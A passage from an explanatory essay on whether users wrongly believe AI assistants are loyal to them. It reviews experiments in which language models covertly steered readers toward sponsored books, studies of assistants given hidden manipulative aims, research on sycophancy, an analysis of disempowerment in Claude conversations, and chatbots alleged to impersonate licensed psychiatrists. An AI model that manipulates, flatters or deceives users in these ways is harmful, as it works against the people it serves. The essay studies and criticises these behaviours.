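Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. With persuasion, the rate was nearly three times that on the search page, and the five models did not differ significantly. In the tests without human users, the models had differed widely in how readily they favoured a sponsor, but there the system prompt only encouraged them to, whereas here it ordered them to. The experiment therefore measures what an assistant can do for a seller who demands it, and provides little evidence about how assistants now on sale behave.

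The models praised nearly every sponsored book in superlatives and often tied it to the reader's stated tastes. They seldom made claims that the catalogue contradicted. The tactics most closely associated with success were directed at the other four books: attaching caveats to them, or describing them in flat, unappealing terms. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this correlation doesn't prove that the caveats caused the success. If they did, it may be because a caveat sounds candid. A reader who hears that a novel "drags in the middle" could easily conclude that the assistant is looking out for her.

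### What people noticed and what they did about it

To calculate detection accuracy, Salvi and colleagues asked people who said they had noticed bias to name the books the system had favoured. The score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Scores were low mainly because so many people noticed nothing. In the plain persuasion version, only 22.3% reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. On the search page, 11.7% reported bias and their guesses were little better than chance, so some people seem to be vaguely suspicious whatever the system does.

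Concealing the persuasion cut the share of people choosing sponsored books by 20.5 points compared with open persuasion, but concealed persuasion still led far more people to choose them than placement did. It also reduced the share of people who noticed bias to a level statistically indistinguishable from that on the search page.

People who were steered did not enjoy the experience any less. They rated it 4.16 out of 5 overall in both the placement and persuasion versions, compared with 3.85 for the search page. People in every group were about equally confident that their book suited them. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings to check whether its assistant treated customers fairly would have found no sign of a problem.

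Little was at stake, since most people in every group preferred $1 to the book they had just chosen. The share keeping the book fell by only about 5 points after people learned of the steering, and the researchers conclude from this that people largely stood by their choices. But only people who had kept the book could switch to the dollar. In the plain persuasion version, about 152 people had kept theirs, and 26 of them (about one in six) switched once they knew. On the search page, 10 out of 133 switched.

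Learning whom the assistant served changed a decision for that one in six. This is the closest these experiments come to meeting the last condition for a delegation misconception, that the belief must affect what people do. But it doesn't show that these people had thought the assistant was loyal. They may have had no view until the researchers told them, or they may simply have resented being tricked.

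### Whether the label did nothing

Salvi and colleagues report that the warning and label did not significantly reduce persuasion. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1. This result is compatible with a modest benefit, so it does not show that labels are useless.

The experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The researchers chose groups of about 400 to detect differences of around 10 points. The standard error of the comparison was 3.5 points, so if the label truly reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, an experiment of this size would find a significant effect only about 37% of the time. Their correction for ten comparisons lowers that chance further.

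However, a large benefit is unlikely. Persuasion raised the share choosing sponsored books by 34.4 points over placement alone. The best estimate is that the warning and label removed about a sixth of that increase, and even at the favourable end of the interval they removed little more than a third.

The timing adds some uncertainty because the two groups took part in separate studies, the plain persuasion group between 19 and 26 January 2026 and the labelled group between 9 and 11 February. Both studies recruited from the same website and used the same checks, so a big difference between the groups is improbable, but a smaller one could create or hide a 5-point effect. OpenAI also began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February. If news of this made some participants warier of chatbots, the label would appear to work slightly better than it did.

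It's also unclear whether people who ignored the label made a mistake. The software assigned sponsorship at random among books that matched the request, and nobody paid for it, so the sponsored book was on average as good as the rest. A participant could see the label, reason that publishers advertise good books too, and choose the book anyway. A label should matter more when the sponsored option costs twice as much, as it did in the flight-booking tests. Salvi and colleagues note that they tested only e-books and that their results may not apply to more expensive purchases.

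The models, meanwhile, promoted just as hard in the labelled version. Sometimes they presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

The labelled group's beliefs are harder to establish. About 60% of them said they had noticed no bias, although all had received a warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered that certain books were sponsored but didn't connect this to what the chatbot was telling them. Or people may not call an openly declared promotion "bias". They were asked whether they had noticed "any bias" in the assistant's recommendations, and someone who expects a shop to promote its stock could truthfully answer no. Kim had the same worry about patients who seemed not to know what their trial was for.

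This group is nevertheless the most interesting for the comparison with medicine, because the researchers told it about the sponsorship, much as consent forms tell patients about random assignment. They hid the sponsorship in the other persuasion versions. A reader who knows that the chatbot promotes certain books, yet takes its doubts about the other four as impartial, would resemble the woman in Appelbaum's interview, who understood random assignment but not that it applied to her. The results don't show whether many readers made this mistake or whether they understood the promotion and liked the sound of the book.

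### Ads beside the answer and ads inside it

Placement alone moved choices very little. When the sponsored book came first in the chatbot's row, people chose it at a rate 4.4 percentage points higher than on the search page. The interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from roughly −1.5 to 10.3 points, so a modest effect is possible. The rate was also significantly above the 20% expected by chance. But the difference between placement and persuasion was almost eight times as large as the difference between placement and the search page.

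If this holds outside the laboratory, OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers matters much more to users than where the ads appear on the screen, because an assistant that keeps the promise gives up most of its power to sell. The comparison isn't exact, because the sponsored books in the experiment were unlabelled and appeared among the chatbot's recommendations, while ChatGPT's ads appear apart from the answer. A separate ad would probably influence people even less, but a user can always ask the assistant whether the advertised product is any good, and the answer can then affect whether they buy it.

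Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which the ads are part of the answer. They built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and worked it into the reply. The 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for about half an hour to write stories, plan meals, draft cover letters and do whatever else they liked. Some got no ads, some unlabelled ads, and some ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each condition had a GPT-4o and a GPT-3.5 version.

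Between two thirds and seven eighths of the people in each advertising group noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant "felt like it was just giving suggestions". About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. Of the six chatbots, the GPT-4o version with unlabelled ads scored highest for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance. However, when another AI model judged replies to a set of standard questions, it scored those with ads lower in every category. Perhaps people find a reply more useful when it names a specific product rather than a type of product. The groups had only 28 to 31 people each, so the ranking could also be partly due to chance.

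Once the participants knew about the ads, many described the practice as manipulative and intrusive. Tang and colleagues also found that people who had seen the label rated the chatbot as less trustworthy, while Salvi and colleagues found at most a modest change in what people chose. The two results are compatible, since a person can find an adviser less trustworthy and still take its advice. The warning in the later experiment reached everyone, so missed labels cannot fully explain its small effect.

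Several participants in Tang's experiment also asked the chatbot itself to stop the ads or explain why it was showing them, and more did this than clicked on the disclosure. This is natural in a conversation, but it means asking the party with the conflict of interest to explain the conflict, which is sensible only if one thinks the chatbot will answer honestly whatever its operator wants. The behaviour hints that at least those few people trusted the chatbot separately from the company, though some may just have been looking for the quickest way to change a setting.

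### Hidden aims in personal advice

People often ask chatbots about more important things than books and brands. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain choose a question they might ask, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges, and rated the statement again.

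Two thirds of the versions of the assistant had a hidden aim, and the rest gave balanced advice. Some of the hidden aims were harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot, selling her things or getting her to share more data, while others were benign, such as encouraging her independence. In the versions with a hidden aim, the software offered the model three manipulative tactics at every turn, for example guilt, flattery or an appeal to what everyone else is doing, and the model could use one or none. Half of all the versions also had a profile of the user's personality, values and income.

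Giving the assistant a hidden harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a user would move towards the harmful belief. If 30% of people would have moved that way otherwise, doubled odds would mean about 46%. The effect measured against balanced advice would be smaller if the comparison group includes people whose assistants were secretly pushing the other way. People's ratings moved by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes people who received balanced advice, so it doesn't measure the effect of the hidden aims.

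Shen and colleagues also found that, with one weak exception, the scores of automated manipulation detectors were unrelated to how far people changed their minds. Their paper describes a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers given only a hidden aim steered people's financial and emotional decisions nearly as well as advisers also given explicit psychological tactics. Users who watch for pushy language may therefore fail to notice that an adviser is steering them.

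People who asked whether companies can be trusted with their data rated a statement close to the subject of loyalty, "Companies generally act in users' best interests", before and after the conversation. The harmful version of the assistant presumably tried to make them agree with it more. Shen and colleagues have published their dataset, so another researcher could probably check whether the assistant succeeded. If it did, an assistant can talk people into part of the false belief about loyalty, although the statement is about companies in general, not the chatbot.

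After the conversation, participants also rated whether their conversational partner "had good intentions" and how manipulative it had been. These questions come closest to asking about loyalty of any in the experiments on hidden aims, but the paper reports no results for either. Even if it did, the answers would reflect how the conversation had gone rather than what people had assumed when they started.

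### Designs that raise trust

An assistant can also gain trust by its manner, even when it has no sponsor. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments with about 1,600 people in which some participants got sycophantic answers about personal conflicts that endorsed what they had done. These participants became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. This suggests that users who judge an adviser's loyalty by how it treats them would sometimes prefer one that serves them worse.

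Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran trials that included a month of repeated conversations with models they had adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking, meaning eager to form a bond with the user. People came to see the relationship-seeking models as relatively more like a friend and less like a tool, which is the confusion Schneier predicted. A developer can therefore shift what kind of thing people take an assistant to be, and people presumably expect a friend to be on their side. But seeing a chatbot as somewhat more like a friend is far from believing that it would turn down a commission for the user's sake.

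### The missing experiment

Salvi, Shen, Tang and their colleagues did not record whom people thought the assistant worked for before letting them use it. In a preliminary survey, Salvi's team asked whether people generally trusted AI to give useful recommendations and whether they worried that it influenced them more than they realised. Shen's team asked whether people trusted AI to be reliable and helpful. These questions are mostly about competence. Tang's participants answered questions about the chatbot only after they had used it.

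A woman who picks the sponsored book without noticing the steering may have falsely believed that the assistant was choosing solely for her. She may also never have thought about whose interests it served, or she may have suspected a sales pitch but felt sure that she could recognise a good book for herself. Undetected steering shows that she was open to influence, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

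Participants knew that they were in a study, and Salvi's chatbot could discuss the experiment if they asked. They may have assumed that disinterested academics had built it, which would be a reasonable belief but quite different from a belief about a company's product. In all three experiments, people also took advice but made the decision themselves, and none let the assistant buy anything unseen.

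An experiment on the delegation misconception could measure people's beliefs some weeks before observing their behavior. Researchers would ask the survey question about two hotels, one of which pays the company a commission, and mix it with unrelated questions so that participants don't become suspicious. They would ask separately how competent participants thought the assistant was. Later, each participant would get real money to spend on something that matters to them, with an assistant whose terms mention a commission, as a real product's might. Participants could let it buy without asking, have it draw up a shortlist, or use it only to answer questions. The researchers would record which they chose and how many alternatives they looked at. Another group would skip the early questions, to show whether asking about loyalty changes how people behave.

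If people who expect an AI to be loyal delegate more and check less than people who are equally impressed by it but don't expect loyalty, the belief probably matters. If there is no difference, the false belief may be common but have no effect on delegation or checking, and it would fail the last condition of the definition. A difference might also arise because people who trust easily are prone both to expect loyalty and to delegate. A trial that used disclosure to change the belief could test whether the belief itself affects delegation.

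Such an experiment would depend heavily on how accurately its questions identify people who hold the false belief about loyalty. Suppose 30% of users hold it, and 60% of them let the assistant buy without asking, compared with 50% of everyone else. If the questions classified everyone correctly, about 900 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the questions were only as accurate as the first validated questionnaire on the therapeutic misconception, they would put many people in the wrong group. The 10-point difference would then shrink to less than 3 points, and the researchers would need about 10,000 participants for the same chance of detecting it.

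## Records of how people defer to AI in ordinary use

Records of people's everyday conversations with chatbots are better evidence of how far they defer to AI than experiments are. People in an experiment know that researchers are watching and usually have little at stake, unlike someone at home who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband. However, the records rarely show why people defer.

### A million and a half conversations with Claude

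Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect her own values. They rated three forms of it:

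- *Reality distortion*: the AI confirms a doubtful belief or makes something up.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to write to a former boyfriend.

To protect privacy, no researcher read these conversations. A small Claude model discarded those that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might raise the risk, including the user's distress and any tendency to treat the AI as an authority. The models then grouped similar cases and summarised them. The quotations in the summaries are illustrative, not verbatim.

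Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate cases were more frequent, especially in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form. The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

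Some users asked Claude to word nearly every message they sent to a person they were attracted to. Claude wrote complete texts, including emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. The users sent the texts more or less unchanged and came back for the next one. In most of the moderate and severe cases of action distortion, users had asked for this kind of direction, and they seldom pushed back.

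These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues checked Opus 4.5 against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. It matched the person exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of everything except the severe cases. False alarms could also inflate the count, as with the questionnaire for patients. If the procedure wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the reported rate, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The procedure also missed cases. In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full procedure would have rated moderate or severe.

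Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they did the study, and they used the company's product to rate conversations with that same product. Their findings are not flattering to Anthropic, which is some reassurance. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations, but they can apply the rating instructions that Sharma and colleagues published to another company's records. The rates would probably differ, since other assistants behave differently and attract different people.

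### Approval and regret

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 Claude conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the period, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

They could not establish the cause. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the release alone can't explain it. Personal matters also made up more of the rated conversations, but the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed, since fewer would have complained about broken code as the models made fewer basic mistakes, and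 personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the ratings.

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe potential for each form of distortion. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't noticed it was false. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

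Signs of such regret appeared in 0.018% of the December sample, or about 270 conversations. A conversation counted only if the user linked what they had done to the AI's influence. One group of about 50 had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. They said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The regret in this group was mostly about having sent words that weren't their own, and the summary mentions no one who felt that Claude had served somebody else.

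High approval doesn't prove that users were badly served, either. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that developers use in training to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In one invented case, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers tell him to stop work and eat. The one classed as disempowering gives orders, while the other adds that he knows his own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the orders higher, and many sensible people in his position would prefer them too. Across 360 such prompts, choosing answers by the model's score did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the approval ratings may simply reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

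### Why deference does not reveal belief

Suppose a woman pastes a message from a man she is seeing into an AI assistant, asks what to reply, and sends the answer word for word. She may believe that the assistant is on her side and nobody else's. She may think only that it writes better than she does, as she might think of an advertising agency. Or she may be tired and not care much what the reply says. The transcript would be the same in each case, but only the first belief could be part of a delegation misconception.

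Sharma and colleagues rated seven things, but not whom users think the AI serves. The closest was "authority projection", which requires a user to explicitly place the AI's judgement above her own, as in "You know better than me". It was rare, and in its most common form users treated the AI as an expert, mentor or adviser. But "You know better than me" is about competence, and a patient could say it to a surgeon she suspects of recommending unnecessary operations.

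A researcher would have to look for other things in the transcript. The quotations in the table are invented.

| What happens | If she thinks the AI is loyal | If she only thinks it is competent | If she does not care |
|---|---|---|---|
| She explains why she asked the AI | "You're not trying to sell me anything." | "You know more about this than I do." | "I just need this done." |
| She learns that a company paid for a recommendation | She is shocked or feels betrayed | She asks whether the product is any good | She carries on |
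| The assistant suggests something that would earn its developer money | She accepts it as readily as any other advice | She may check this advice but not its grammar corrections | She accepts it if that is the least trouble |

A user's own explanation is the best evidence, provided nobody prompted it. Other evidence is harder to find. Few users learn of a payment in the middle of a conversation, and if a user compares prices in another window, the transcript won't show it. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether the same person trusted the AI about recipes but was wary of it about insurance. Most transcripts will contain neither kind of evidence, and its absence is compatible with all three states of mind.

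The false beliefs that users adopted, according to their summaries, include some about "AI consciousness and corporate abuse". These are the closest the summaries come to recording a belief about whose side the AI is on. Someone who thinks a company is mistreating a conscious chatbot certainly distinguishes the chatbot from the company, and might well expect the chatbot to side with her against it. But these cases are extreme and tell us little about people who want help with a cover letter.

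Anthropic or another developer could add an eighth rating for remarks about whose interests the AI serves. But users who ask an AI "Who pays you?" are probably more suspicious than most. It would be better to ask a random sample of users the survey questions about loyalty just after a conversation, and to compare their answers with what they had delegated. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users to learn how they experience these conversations.

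### The Heppner ruling

Legal disputes can provide evidence that transcripts lack, because a court can make people explain under oath what they believed. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* on whether prosecutors could read a defendant's conversations with Claude. Rakoff (2026) wrote that he knew of no earlier American decision on the question.

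Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, a former company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he has pleaded not guilty. After he knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence, which his lawyers had not suggested he do. Agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege over them, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice.

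Rakoff rejected the claim. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner did not maintain that it was. Recognised privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, here with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline. Rakoff held that no such relationship "exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform like Claude. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He found the purpose of the conversations a closer question, but noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

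Rakoff also denied the documents work-product protection, a separate protection for material prepared for litigation, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for them. He suggested that if they had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. Any protection would then have come from the lawyers' role, not from anything Anthropic owed to Heppner. Other courts may see work product differently. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* discusses the ruling alongside *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product made with AI.

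Rakoff's "could exist" is sweeping, but he was ruling on privilege. He did not consider Lange's argument that a company might take on fiduciary duties by the way it designs an assistant.

The ruling contains little about what Heppner believed. He gave Claude information that he had learned from his lawyers, which suggests that he either expected it to stay private or never thought about it. Expecting a lawyer's confidentiality from a software company would be part of a false belief about loyalty, but he may equally have thought of Claude as a notebook. The claim of privilege came from his lawyers, who had an obvious reason to make it once the government had the documents. There is no sign that Anthropic encouraged a mistake. Claude said that it was not a lawyer when prosecutors asked, but the ruling does not record whether Heppner ever did.

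### Chatbots that claim a licence

Some chatbots have presented themselves to users as professionals. Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio host invented characters that people can talk to. In June 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission, and the attorneys general and licensing boards of every state, to investigate both platforms. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Complaint and Request for Investigation* (2025), which announced the filing, therapy characters had impersonated licensed therapists, given made-up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

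The promise of confidentiality is the most relevant to loyalty, because a user could know she was talking to a program and still believe it was bound to keep her secrets, as a therapist is.

*TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (2025), an announcement by the Tech Justice Law Project, another member of the coalition, describes users as "tricked into thinking" that a trained professional is advising them. This is an advocate's description, not users' own testimony. The complaint also cites a character described as a licensed therapist, and TechSpot reports that people had exchanged 46 million messages with it. That figure doesn't show how many people wrote the messages or how many believed the licence was real, and some were surely playing along.

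When the American Psychological Association complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Character.AI chatbots posing as psychologists, a company spokesperson defended the product by pointing to a notice at the foot of each chat, Futurism reports. The notice told users that the character was "not a real person" and that they should treat what it said as fiction. Characters that claimed to be psychologists contradicted the notice, and nobody recorded which users believed.

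The most detailed case is Pennsylvania's lawsuit of May 2026. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reports that the state's investigator opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Michigan Public (2026) recounts the exchange the state alleges. The investigator said they felt sad and empty, and the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and licences in Britain and Pennsylvania, and gave a false licence number. When asked whether it could judge if medication might help, it said this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

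If the allegations are true, responsibility for the deception is divided. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* explains that users can create characters that present themselves as professionals, so a member of the public may have written Emilie's description. But the company's system produced the replies, and the state holds the company responsible. Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Texas has also opened an investigation into the company.

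The person in this exchange was a state employee who was posing as a patient and knew that Emilie was a chatbot. Pennsylvania may never need to find a real patient whom Emilie deceived, because its Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence from claiming to be a doctor. A court could therefore rule for the state without evidence of what any user believed.

A person who believed Emilie's false claim to be a licensed psychiatrist would understandably expect loyalty, since many people think a psychiatrist must put her patients first. Because the person's mistake would start with that claim, we could learn little from such a case about users of a general assistant that readily says it is not a doctor or a lawyer.

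### What a court case could prove

Credible testimony from one user that she thought her chatbot was bound to put her first would prove that the false belief about loyalty occurs. Neither Heppner's case nor Pennsylvania's includes such testimony. Heppner's case shows that a man facing criminal charges typed his lawyers' information into a commercial service. Pennsylvania's case shows, if the state's allegations hold up, that a chatbot told someone who seemed depressed that it was a licensed doctor. Testimony from Emilie's regular users would be more useful, although people suing a company benefit from saying it deceived them.

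Court records can't show how common the error is, however many convincing witnesses they include, because people go to court when something has gone badly wrong. A traveller who wrongly trusts an agent and overpays $20 for a hotel won't sue, and may never find out. Users who understood the arrangement have no complaint, so they don't appear in the records either.

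## What disclosure achieves in clinical research and paid advice

When people misjudge whose side an adviser is on, the usual remedy is to tell them. Character.AI put a notice under its chats, OpenAI labels its ads, and advertising law consists largely of duties to disclose. Medicine and finance have relied on disclosure for decades, and researchers in both fields have tested it in randomised experiments, whose results any disclosure about AI would have to improve on.

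### Rewritten forms and longer conversations

A patient's signature on a trial consent form is weak evidence that the patient understood it. *Interactive Informed Consent* cites a 1982 study of veterans' hospitals in which 28% of the research patients with signed forms on file did not know they were research subjects. It also describes an emergency-department study of 1,312 people who agreed to take a survey after an assistant had explained it aloud. Only about half read the two-page consent form at all, and most of those spent less than a minute on it.

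In 2004 Flory and Emanuel, of the US National Institutes of Health, reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve consent. Only three of the 12 videos and computer presentations improved understanding. Six of the 15 rewritten forms did, but five of those results came from trials of limited quality. Longer conversations helped in three of five trials, and they concluded that spending more time talking one-on-one with participants seemed to work best. In an interview for *Study needed on consent process*, Emanuel said of videos, "there's no evidence it's going to work."

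*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) extended the review to 54 interventions and pooled the results of 22.

| Method | Number tested | Significantly improved understanding | Pooled effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video or computer presentation | 16 | 31% | 0.30, not significant |
| Rewritten form | 22 | 41% | 1.73 |
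| Longer conversation | 6 | 50% | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 33% | not pooled |
| Other | 7 | 29% | not pooled |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. An effect of 1 standard deviation means that the average person who got the new method scored better than about 84% of those who got the old one. The effect of 1.73 for a rewritten form is therefore very large, but most of it comes from studies in which people imagined joining a trial. The effect was 2.23 in eight such simulations and 0.57 in three real studies, where the confidence interval just included zero.

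The gains look even smaller in raw scores. Nishimura and colleagues list seven comparisons of rewritten forms in real studies, and the median gain was 2 percentage points. The only significant gain, from 30% to 47%, came from 44 new mothers whose form asked them to opt out of a study instead of opting in. In another study, elderly readers given a larger typeface scored 6 points lower.

Conversation did better in real studies, though the results varied. An extra telephone call from a cancer nurse raised patients' scores from 66% to 83%, and a procedure that made doctors disclose everything raised them from 62% to 74%. Of two other attempts, one raised scores by 3 points and the other did not raise them at all. The pooled effect is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives 0.53 and its text gives 1.03. The larger figure depends heavily on a single real study with an effect of 2.06, while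 the three simulations averaged 0.66.

Researchers often fear that patients who understand a trial will refuse to join it. In the studies where Nishimura and colleagues could check actual enrolment, it held steady or rose in all but one, which required doctors to disclose everything. A 1998 review, summarised in *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies*, also linked more information and more time to reflect with lower consent rates, so the fear has some basis.

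Newer reviews examine electronic consent. In 20 studies with 6,769 participants covered by *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a 2023 review, understanding was either better with electronic consent than with paper or not significantly different. *Comparing a Multimedia Digital Informed Consent Tool With Traditional Paper-Based Methods* cites a 2019 review in which 67% of studies found a benefit, counting any study in which at least one measured outcome improved.

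Nearly all these studies measured whether people could recall facts about a trial. Participants do fairly well on some of these facts. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* and found that about three quarters of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time. A trial's purpose can be much harder to understand. In one real study that Nishimura and colleagues include, only 17% of cancer patients who read a brochure could identify what the study was for. A touch-screen presentation raised the figure to 34%.

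People can also learn the facts and keep the misconception. *Free Testing and PrEP without Outing Myself to Parents* asked teenagers about hypothetical trials of drugs that prevent HIV infection, and compared random assignment to a coin toss. The teenagers seemed to understand what this meant for their choice, but over half still assumed that the investigator would give them whichever drug best suited their health.

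### A lesson before the consent form

Christopher and colleagues tried to reduce the misconception directly. Between May 2015 and October 2016 they recruited people being treated for heart disease, cancer, depression, diabetes or high blood pressure at clinics in Massachusetts, and 154 completed the study. Each person watched a narrated consent presentation on a tablet for an imaginary trial in their own disease, modelled on real trials. People with diabetes, for example, heard about a trial comparing an experimental inhaled insulin with an approved one. Beforehand, 74 of the 154, chosen at random, watched a 12-minute lesson that the researchers call scientific reframing.

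The lesson explained that the researchers do not know which treatment is better, and would have no reason to run the trial if they did. It gave the reasons for random assignment, blinding and limits on doses and other medicines, and stressed that these rules serve the science and do not improve participants' care. The wording was simple. According to *A simulated clinical trial to reduce therapeutic misconception*, a poster about the project, the slides included questions such as why doctors can't choose the treatment, and listed the features of ordinary treatment and clinical trials for comparison.

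Afterwards everyone answered Appelbaum's ten-statement questionnaire, scored from 10 to 50. People who had only the ordinary consent presentation averaged 30.9, and those who also had the lesson averaged 24.9. The 6-point difference is about half a standard deviation and exceeds the 5 points the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. They describe it as equivalent to changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right.

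The paper's abstract gives 26.4 instead of 24.9, which would make the difference 4.5 points, below the threshold. The text and table both give 24.9, which fits the stated 6-point difference, so that is probably the unadjusted average. The abstract's figure may be adjusted for education, since a 4.5-point difference with the abstract's margins of error gives a p-value of about 0.02, close to the 0.017 that the researchers report after controlling for education.

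Either way, the test was easy. The questionnaire came straight after a lesson that had more or less supplied the answers, and nobody checked what people believed a week later. Someone who has just heard that a trial's rules do not exist for her benefit can repeat this without applying it to herself, as the woman in Appelbaum's interview did with random assignment. The participants were also mostly white and better educated than average. The lesson seemed to help people at every level of education, though those with less schooling had higher scores to begin with.

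The researchers then asked whether people would join the trial if they had to decide at once. In the ordinary group 56.3% said yes, compared with 52.4% in the lesson group (although the paper's count, 38 out of 74, is 51.4%). The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect either way. The published counts are compatible with the lesson cutting enrolment by about 20 percentage points or raising it by about 10. In the lecture that Psychiatric News reported in 2021, Appelbaum, who worked on the study, said that researchers' worries about recruitment appeared to be unwarranted, but these results are too imprecise to show that.

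### Whether the misconception changes the decision

Christopher and colleagues also found that people who would join a trial had nearly the same average score (27.9) as people who would not (27.8). If the misconception drew patients into trials, the willing should have scored higher. Judging by the published margins of error, a true gap of as much as 5 points is unlikely. Among the teenagers in the HIV study, expecting personal treatment likewise had no significant correlation with choosing to take part.

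This counts against the claim that the misconception decides who enrols, and Wendler, who thinks its importance is exaggerated, could fairly cite it. But the enrolment decisions were hypothetical, and the questionnaire misclassifies so many people that it would blur a real difference. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. One man may agree to enrol because he thinks the study will tailor the treatment to him, while another with the same belief may decline because his own doctor already does that.

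A false belief can also affect decisions after enrollment. A woman may join a trial out of altruism, not because of the misconception, and then stay on a failing drug for months because she is sure that the staff would have changed it if it weren't working. A yes-or-no question on the first day would not detect the effect of that belief.

The result makes no difference under the Chapel Hill definition, but a delegation misconception has to affect what people do. The therapeutic misconception, the best-studied error of this kind in medicine, would not meet that standard on the evidence about enrolment.

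Nobody seems to have published a test of the lesson on patients who were deciding about a real trial. In 2021, Appelbaum described such a test as still to come. *The effect of animated consent material on participants' willingness to enrol*, a research plan from the same year, uses the same questionnaire and repeats it after a week, which would show whether any improvement lasts, but its surgical trial is also hypothetical. MRCT Center's *June 2025 Bioethics Collaborative Summary* (2025) describes a meeting where members still worried that people, especially those with little access to healthcare, would confuse research with care when trials recruit in places such as retail pharmacies.

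### Why telling people often fails

Patients tend to interpret new facts about a trial in terms of their own illness. A patient who is told that a computer will assign the drugs may conclude that it will choose them based on her case. The lesson came before the consent form so that people would already have another way to interpret what it said. Christopher and colleagues suggest that the lesson may have prevented the misconception instead of correcting it.

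The setting encourages participants to see research as medical care. *Participants' Comprehension of the Informed Consent in an Epidemiological Study* reports interviews with people in a dementia study who saw the consent form as a customary procedure with no alternative. They felt they had to sign it without asking questions, as they did when they received medical care. Hospitals and medical bodies also advertise trials as good treatment. Heynemann and colleagues quote an Australian cancer centre's slogan, "Clinical Trial Care is Good Care", and American guidelines stating that the best management of any cancer patient is in a trial. All this makes it harder for a consent form to convey the difference between research and care.

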